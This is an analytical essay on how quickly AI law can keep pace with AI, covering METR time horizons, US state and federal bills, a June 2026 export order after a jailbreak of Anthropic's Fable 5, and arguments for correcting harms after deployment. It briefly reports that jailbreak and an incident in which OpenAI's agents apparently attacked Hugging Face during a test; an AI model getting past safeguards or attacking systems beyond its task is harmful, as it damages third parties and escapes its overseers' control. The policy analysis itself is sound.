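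METR found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates for the period since 2024 are mostly between three and four and a half months. Over 24 months, a three-month doubling time would give 256-fold growth, while four and a half months would give about 40-fold. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the current rate is especially uncertain.

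Suppose the best models have a 15-minute horizon when a legislator introduces a bill. Two years later, their horizon would be about 2 hours 40 minutes at the slower rate and 16 hours at the faster one. A model with a 16-hour horizon could do two days of a programmer's work rather than fix one bug, though it would still fail at such tasks half the time.

A time horizon 11 or 64 times longer does not necessarily make AI 11 or 64 times more harmful. A model with a very short horizon can already write a convincing fraudulent letter, and a longer horizon adds little to that danger. For a cyberattack that takes an expert ten hours, the risk may barely change until models can do tasks of that length, and then rise sharply. METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much of the work in a hospital or a bank.

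A law usually becomes outdated in steps, when one of its definitions stops fitting the products on sale, rather than at the rate the horizon grows. The AI Act's original categories became inadequate when companies began to sell one model for thousands of purposes. California's ban on AI-only firing decisions, however, would need no amendment even if the horizon grew 64-fold, because a person would still have to take part in the decision. The formula is useful mainly as a warning to legislators against writing today's capabilities into a definition.

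### The United States in December 2026

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have written most of the binding rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) summarises the main ones for frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials. An Illinois law will also require developers to hire independent auditors. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in 2027.

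The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit new models for safety testing 30 days before release. Lobbyists reportedly got this period shortened from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Companies that break these commitments face no penalty under the accord.

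Congress has spent much of its effort on preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that an attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

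In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but still let them regulate how people use them. The draft would presumably leave the Illinois law on AI therapy in force but block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

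In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that independent auditors would check compliance every six months and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

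The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight committees would have had to consider it. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The most important of these bills for frontier models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for extra duties. Both thresholds count only the computing used in training. As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

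On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaces this clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one remain in force. Suppose federal law gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and a state requires a report within three. Under floor preemption, the developer has to meet the state's deadline, which would be void if the federal rule were a ceiling.

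Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that she may go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Its chances improved in November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump can still veto a bill.

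### Three weeks in June

The US government acted much faster in June 2026, using a power it already had. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and got the model to identify software flaws.

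On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the US had previously applied export controls to the chips used to train AI models, but never to a model itself.

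The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, under the terms in the Commerce Secretary's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for releasing future models.

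The episode took three weeks, from release to restored access, compared with 79 months for the AI Act's main high-risk duties. There is a good argument for such a power. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the order, but they accept that a model this good at cyberattacks could help a hostile group damage banks or infrastructure if the model's safeguards failed. A government that believed such an attack was about to happen could not wait for Congress.

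The order was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge advised for decisions made in ignorance. But he also wanted people to be able to discover mistakes, and outsiders could not judge this decision because the government had not explained it. Anthropic's own tests suggested that the danger was small. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The company had an interest in concluding that the danger was small, but if that conclusion was right, the government had no good reason to single out Fable 5. According to a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, other developers should have been getting letters too if like cases deserve like treatment.

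Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, but the order would have let the Americans keep using the model if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. It also cut off foreign allies who wanted Mythos 5 to protect their systems. Chatham House reports that the EU won access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

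Legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman argue in *Presidential Regulation* (2025) that presidents increasingly regulate the economy themselves because Congress is deadlocked and courts often strike down ambitious agency rules. Judges defer most to the president on foreign affairs and national security, which gives presidents a reason to present domestic problems as foreign ones. Meyer and Sitaraman find the resulting regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules.

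AI policy had already shown how unstable executive orders can be. President Biden's 2023 order set up a scheme for developers to give the Commerce Department the results of safety tests on powerful models, but Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the scheme was meant to reveal the kind of risk that the Trump administration later reacted to. We cannot know whether it would have prevented the June order, but officials would at least have had an established way to get test results. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), a person familiar with the dispute said that an agreed standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks might have avoided the export controls.

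Anthropic has since begun to draft such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack would take and how easily someone could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on added capability.

Some critics worry that such orders will make developers less open. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson expect companies to hold back new models if the government can withdraw one without explanation (quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). Anthropic received the order even though it had previewed its model for the government and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The law firm HSF Kramer therefore asks in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary the pre-release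 review is. OpenAI soon limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also think the order pushed foreign customers towards Chinese models. The day after the order, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released an open-weight model and advertised that anyone could use it in any country. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can explain little more than the advertising. Foreign customers may have lost trust, but a few announcements in one week are weak evidence of that compared with what they buy over the next few years.

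The June order shows that a government can stop a model within days, but it is a much worse guide to how governments should decide which models to stop. Anthropic wants the government to have a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Other developers reached a similar view. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, executives whose industry had donated heavily to Trump in the hope of deregulation were asking for formal rules.

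### How much of the delay is a choice

Ramzanali, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, and Lenhart blame the American delay on what they call regulatory debt. Programmers take on technical debt when they use a shortcut that makes every later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up similarly when a government stretches laws written for other purposes instead of passing ones that suit a new technology. The use of export controls against a jailbreak is a good example.

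The US still has no general privacy law for the companies that collect the data developers use to train AI models, although a federal committee recommended basic privacy rules in 1973. The committee said that nobody should keep secret databases, that people should be able to see and correct their records, and that organisations should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Congress applied these principles to federal agencies the next year, but not to companies. It then passed narrow privacy laws for one industry or scandal at a time, including a 1988 law that protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

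The speed of AI doesn't explain that gap, since Congress has had more than fifty years to fill it. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection, but this could cause delays of its own. Agreeing on all of that would probably take much longer than passing a bill on incident reporting, and they concede that a partial measure may be better than nothing. Programmers make a similar choice when they deliberately take on some technical debt, because a product that works today can be worth the extra trouble later.

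The preemption fight is better evidence of political choice, because members of Congress disagree more about who should regulate developers than about what the rules should require. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Congress could have passed rules on these without overriding state law, but much of the industry now insists that a federal bill include preemption. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers would also have preempted state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, the company promised to rewrite parts of it.

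The industry has a case for one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December debate in which Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, noted that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. A large company can hire lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may leave the state. The CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes.

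Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He objected to a three-year freeze on state law because "three years is a lifetime in AI". By the earlier formula, a capability measure would grow about 35-fold over three years at the slower rate and 512-fold at the faster one. A freeze would do the most damage if Congress then failed to update federal rules, and Congress's record since 1973 gives states some reason to fear that.

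China's experience also suggests that the pace of AI does not determine the pace of law. China introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, for synthetic media in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. They may be right, but much of the Chinese review concerns political content, so it is weak evidence of how long a serious test for dangerous capabilities would take. Chinese regulators also do not have to win over an elected opposition.

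The UK government can't blame parliament for delay, because it has a large majority there. It promised binding rules for the most powerful models in July 2024, but its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill. After a summit that same month, the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. These may help in a crisis, but neither creates duties for developers.

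Technology causes some of the delay. The EU had to rethink its law when general-purpose models arrived, and nobody can write a good standard for a test that researchers haven't invented yet. But some of the delay comes from political decisions that faster drafting would not have changed. European legislators postponed the high-risk duties, Trump revoked the American reporting scheme, and members of Congress tied federal safety rules to preemption.

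The new Congress could decide differently. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential". But none of the three speakers at the December debate expected a comprehensive law within a year. Some lawmakers want a single committee to handle AI, which might help the next bill avoid what happened to the 269-page draft. According to a *Semafor* report cited by Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic committee leaders are already lobbying against the idea in the House because it would take power from their committees.

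## Why work out problems after deployment?

Some people see slow lawmaking as an advantage. They think that legislators know too little about AI to write good rules yet, and that everyone will learn fastest if people use it. The scholars, free-market advocates and AI companies who hold this view disagree about how much regulation it allows.

### Five premises and a value judgement

Most versions of the argument rely on the same claims:

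1. Nobody can foresee the harms of a new technology in enough detail to write good rules against them.
2. Ordinary use brings those harms to light.
3. Courts, regulators and developers can then correct them, mostly with powers they already have.
4. Delay costs lives and income, because people go without whatever the technology would have given them.
5. Rules written early are hard to change, so they preserve their authors' mistakes.

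All five claims are empirical, and any of them could be true of one AI product and false of another. Even if all five are true, the conclusion depends on a value judgement that it is acceptable for some people to suffer harm that earlier rules would have prevented so that others can benefit sooner. It also depends on society being able to recover from its errors, which is the assumption critics attack most.

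In the strong version of the argument, governments should make no special rules for AI until someone has shown harm. In the moderate version, developers release their systems in steps, watch what happens and correct what goes wrong, and governments may require them to do so. The strong version depends on all five claims, while the moderate one depends mostly on the second and third, that use reveals harm and that someone will then correct it.

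### Trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made the classic case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation (preventing a danger before it appears) from resilience (coping with dangers as they appear and learning from them). He thought anticipation suited dangers that people can predict and already know how to prevent. For other dangers he preferred trial and error, and he complained that regulators increasingly wanted trials without errors. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) quotes Wildavsky's objection that people cannot act at all if they must first know how everything will turn out.

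Wildavsky also pointed out that the same activity can make people both safer and less safe. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting at home, but regular running lowers the overall risk. A regulator who counted only deaths during runs would ban jogging and shorten lives. He argued that richer societies are safer because they can afford hospitals and sturdy buildings. A rule that makes a country poorer may therefore cause deaths that nobody connects with the rule.

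Experience with AI gives some support to his doubts about foresight. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Past records contained that information, but a patient who still needs the warning has not yet been prescribed them.

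Forecasts about how AI will affect society have overestimated some effects and missed others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had not happened on the scale they feared. The popularity of AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers.

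These cases support trial and error, but they don't show that the first trial has to be a general release. A supervised trial in a few hospitals would probably have exposed the sepsis tool's weakness before doctors elsewhere came to depend on it.

Use also has to reveal the harm to someone who can act on it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research institute LawAI, discusses two incidents from 2026 that came to light only later. OpenAI did not report the first, which involved RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason. A developer can therefore learn from an incident without regulators or other developers learning anything from it.

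### Leaving it to existing law

Thierer mainly objects to making innovators get officials' approval first. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that this requirement would lead to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. He would still let people injured by a product sue, alone or as a group, and let agencies enforce consumer protection law and recall dangerous products. He would add soft law, meaning standards and codes of practice that courts cannot enforce but that can be revised quickly. One example is the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is meant to address new risks as they emerge instead of listing them all in advance.

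As an exception, Thierer would allow the strictest precautions against harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons qualify and some police profiling may. The "or" leaves it unclear whether meeting one condition is enough. If it is, a model that could help someone make a pathogen might qualify as potentially catastrophic, even though nobody can say how probable the catastrophe is. If the harm must also be highly probable, almost nothing will qualify before it has happened. Thierer wants critics to prove their case by weighing costs against benefits, which suggests the narrower reading.

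Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, comes closer to the strong version. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the ordinary law of injury, contract, fraud and crime is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions. In his history, people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, as they did with novels, comic books, radio and video games. He gives three reasons to distrust laws written for one technology:

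- Legislators lack knowledge that is scattered among many people and keeps changing.
- Large companies have the most at stake, so they end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them.
- Agencies face so many procedures that they stop updating their rules, a problem lawyers call ossification.

Judges, by contrast, decide one dispute at a time with the facts in front of them. Dickinson accepts that law must sometimes change, but wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

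A 2024 Canadian case shows how well a problem can be handled after deployment, even without an AI law. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal held the airline responsible for the false statement and ordered it to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

But that case was easy because it involved one company, one false statement and a small loss that the customer could document. An applicant rejected by a hiring program may never find out that a program made the decision, and so may never sue. When a family blames a chatbot for a suicide, a court has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who are wary of rules made in advance, think uncertainty about causation seriously limits what liability can do. Damages also compensate much better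 for a small financial loss than for a death.

Ossification also weakens the case for waiting, because an agency too slow to correct an old rule will probably be slow to write the first one when harm appears. Thierer cites a Deloitte survey which found that American agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. That is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show how many of those rules had become harmful. Dickinson praises the common law for changing so little. He would presumably answer that a broad principle against fraud ages better than a technical rule about one product. That seems right, but it supports writing AI laws in general terms as much as it supports not writing them.

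### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor share Dickinson's dislike of rigid rules, but they want more regulation than he does. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factory owners little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains came only after the owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too, however fast the models improve. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

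If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to notice problems and respond. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced limits on trading, including automatic pauses. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments "can and must" regulate new uses of AI that have serious consequences. They also support incident reporting, transparency duties and protection for whistleblowers. They object to rules that fix a category in place too soon. A law that classifies all AI in hiring as high-risk, for instance, may treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software that rejects applicants.

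The argument that AI is adopted slowly does not cover deliberate misuse. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new tool, but a criminal can start using it the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in their May 2026 update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. To counter misuse, they rely on resilience, which for them includes preparing for harm as well as recovering from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into email filters and browser warnings than into getting models to refuse.

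They also think that giving people powerful tools often helps defenders more than attackers. For years, automated programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these programs, and defenders now use them routinely to examine their own systems, which they can do more thoroughly than an outsider can. An incident in July 2026 fits this view. *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safeguards on American models hindered its defence, so it used a Chinese open model instead.

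The same attack is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their 2025 guide, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a test. In that case, the harm came before deployment, so society had no chance to adapt to the system gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of anticipated harm, if it falls on those who make a tool instead of those who misuse it, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The government's order against Anthropic the following month had all three features. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release much milder, and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

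They doubt that stricter controls would gain much more than time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. To hold back dangerous capabilities for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which products companies may release. They are wary of such powers because of the American government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s. Officials worried that criminals would use encryption, limited its export and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The controls were later relaxed, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

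Part of their case is the political argument that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count forecasts of AI catastrophe among these beliefs. But someone who would have to live with the danger might just as reasonably reject a developer's belief that it is small. The principle is a better argument against very restrictive measures than for preferring release whenever experts disagree.

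Resilience also depends on government action that has mostly not happened. Schools, hospitals and power companies need help finding and fixing weaknesses in their systems, and laboratories need better ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American response has been underwhelming, and blame a political system with too many opportunities to block action. A government that neither restricts dangerous models nor pays for defences against them has in effect adopted the strong version of the argument, even if no one chose it.

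The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's main assumptions, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that governments can give speculative risks a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they might be wrong, especially if companies achieve recursive self-improvement.

### Releasing in steps

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, releasing successive systems in steps so that each release informs the safeguards of the next. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says this allows "society and AI to co-evolve" while the stakes are fairly low. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do intellectual work about as well as people. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, repeated the idea in *Our principles* (2026), which says that society has to contend with each new level of capability and that this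 takes time.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI argues that releasing AI systems improves safety. The company once expected AI to change suddenly from a toy into something that transformed the world. Early systems would then have taught developers little about the one that mattered, and they could only have practised being careful. OpenAI now thinks progress is continuous, so developers can learn about the next system from the current one, and people learn most about the current one by using it.

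The argument therefore depends on how closely each generation of models resembles the next. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a decent chance of killing everyone, companies should wait until they know how to build it safely.

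OpenAI's idea of co-evolution also leaves out lock-in. A school that redesigns its courses around ChatGPT has adapted to it, but would find it harder to give up. Releasing in steps gives institutions time to object only if the steps are far enough apart. In the 32 months between ChatGPT's release and the date the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4o and its first reasoning models.

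People also disagree about how much evidence of danger should be needed to delay a release. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced. Miles Brundage, who once led the company's policy research, objected when OpenAI gave a similar account in 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) reports that he thought this account favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He had good reason to worry. GPT-2 did little harm, but that does not mean caution was a mistake, particularly when OpenAI still released larger and larger versions over nine months and published the full model in November 2019.

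OpenAI promises more caution than Brundage feared. It says the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it may limit dangerous models to trusted users. Altman writes that the company will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in. This approach is closer to the precautionary principle than to Thierer's position.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says almost all uses of current AI should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and opposes separate rules in each of the 50 states. It makes an exception for superintelligence, which it says nobody should deploy without being able to control. So for systems at the level of late 2025, OpenAI accepted the moderate version as a description of its own duties but asked lawmakers for something close to the strong version.

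### What delay costs

Self-driving cars provide one of the clearest arguments that delaying deployment can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND simulated two policies. One allowed self-driving cars on the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they were 75% or 90% safer. In most scenarios the earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

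The reason is that delaying a safer technology can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and self-driving cars that are 10% safer could replace all of them. Each year of delay would mean 4,000 more deaths. In practice the cars would replace drivers gradually, so fewer lives would be saved at first, but the cars might also improve faster with more time on the road. This faster improvement is an assumption of the simulation, and it could fail if a few terrible crashes turned the public against the cars.

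However, even the earlier policy includes a rule that applies before deployment, because someone has to show that the cars are 10% safer before they go on sale. The RAND study is a good argument against demanding near perfection, but not against requiring evidence of safety.

Slow diffusion makes some delays less harmful than they look. If a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around AI, a three-month test before a model's release will delay the benefits by at most three months, and perhaps not at all if the hospital wasn't ready to use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of diffusion therefore weakens the common objection that testing before release holds up the benefits. Delays of many years, or rules that stop organisations from experimenting, would do much more harm.

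### What early rules cost

Regulating a technology can reduce the number of products available, as appears to have happened when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and developers launched new apps at half the previous rate in the following quarters.

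The economists then modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one. They used the model to compare the app market in the long run with and without the GDPR. They estimated that the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third.

The losses are so large mainly because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose developers launch 1,000 apps a year and ten become popular. If a law halves the number of launches and developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, users lose about five popular apps. If developers could predict this, they would drop the weakest 500 and users would hardly notice. The case for permissionless innovation rests on the same reasoning, since a regulator cannot block only the ideas that would have failed.

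A critical reply, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps the law drove out. Google had begun removing outdated apps and improving its review process in 2017. Apple's App Store, which was subject to the same law, had no similar drop. The EU also accounted for less than 20% of app revenue, so it is less likely that European law alone made so many developers around the world give up. The reply concludes that outsiders can hardly separate the effect of the GDPR from that of Google's own actions without data that only Google has. These objections are strong for the apps that disappeared but weaker for the fall in new launches, though stricter review could have discouraged those too.

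Apps also disappear in large numbers over time. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that only 33.9% of the approximately 958,000 apps its researchers had collected in 2017 were still on the Play Store in early 2020, a loss of roughly 35% a year if the rate was constant. The period includes both the GDPR and Google's removals, so we can't infer the normal rate from these figures, but they make the disappearance of a third of apps look less extraordinary.

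The same researchers looked for addresses of tracking companies in the apps' code. The median app contained 9 in 2017 and 11 in 2020, and the share of apps with at least one rose from 88% to 91%. The GDPR may therefore have done a lot of harm without reducing tracking much. But the code does not show how much data an app sent or whether it asked for consent first, and we don't know how much tracking there would have been without the law.

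The GDPR is also an odd example of an early rule. It replaced a European law from 1995 and took effect about ten years after the main app stores opened. If the study is right, it shows that a broad and demanding law can suppress experiments, but it shows little about whether the same law would have done more or less damage if it had come sooner.

### The internet after 1997

Defenders of the strong version most often cite the internet. In July 1997 the Clinton administration announced a policy that the private sector should lead electronic commerce and governments should avoid undue restrictions on it. The R Street Institute, the free-market think tank that published one of Thierer's papers on AI, credits this permissive approach with helping to start the digital revolution and turn American technology companies into global powerhouses. It is hard to say how much was due to policy, because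 the United States also had plentiful venture capital, strong universities and a large domestic market. But requiring approval for every new website would surely have prevented many useful ones.

The American internet is an imperfect test of relying on existing law, however, because Congress passed a new law for it in 1996. That law, Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Without it, people defamed by a website's users could have sued the site, and judges would have gradually worked out how far the site was responsible. Dickinson recommends this kind of gradual correction, which Section 230 largely ruled out. A permissive rule can also become as hard to change as a restrictive one, and Section 230 has changed little in 30 years.

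Social media is the hardest case for people who admire this precedent. Facebook started in 2004, but a large group of US states did not sue its owner over alleged harm to young users until October 2023. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces arguably failed here and that regulators acted slowly. They compare social media with transport, where investigators can often trace a car crash to a faulty part and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that an app made a teenager depressed, and researchers still disagree about whether apps have this effect. Competition made things worse, as TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms.

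Facebook had some of the evidence years before the lawsuits. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal documents that included the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. People's use of Instagram had revealed a possible harm, but those who knew about it had the least to gain from publicising it.

Defenders of the 1997 policy can reasonably reply that nobody then could have written a sensible rule for recommendation algorithms on phones that did not exist. When Congress legislated about online dangers in 1996, it worried about indecent material, and the Supreme Court struck down much of that law the following year. Since researchers still disagree about social media, an early ban might also have been a mistake, like the old campaigns against comic books. Late rules can go wrong too. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media companies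 to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state, and another, Mastodon, said it lacked the means to comply.

This reply is a reasonable argument against a detailed law written in 1997, but a much weaker excuse for inaction in the decades that followed. Governments could have required large platforms to share data with independent researchers without first predicting what they would find. The data might have settled some of the questions that still divide researchers, or at least shown parents and legislators what Facebook already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar lesson for AI. They expect some uses to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they want governments to start collecting evidence early because nobody knows yet which will be which.

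### Who profits from early release

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, because it makes money from new models only once customers can use them, and delay gives its competitors a chance to catch up. But Dickinson, Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who do not sell frontier models, so the argument cannot simply be a sales pitch. Dickinson points out that regulation can also serve commercial interests, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one.

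In *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, Edesess (2026), a mathematician and economist in Hong Kong, wants an industry consortium to set standards first and governments to wait. He admits that the consortium's advice could be self-serving, but thinks the industry is most likely to know which rules would work. His main example is Anthropic's decision to share its Mythos model with only about 50 large technology firms so that they could fix flaws in their software before criminals found them. He asks how anyone could have written a regulation that required this.

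Anthropic's decision restricted a model before its public release. If that was wise, as Edesess believes, then someone sometimes has to judge a model's dangers before the public has used it. A company with more debts or fewer scruples might have decided differently, and under Edesess's proposal nobody outside the industry could have overruled it.

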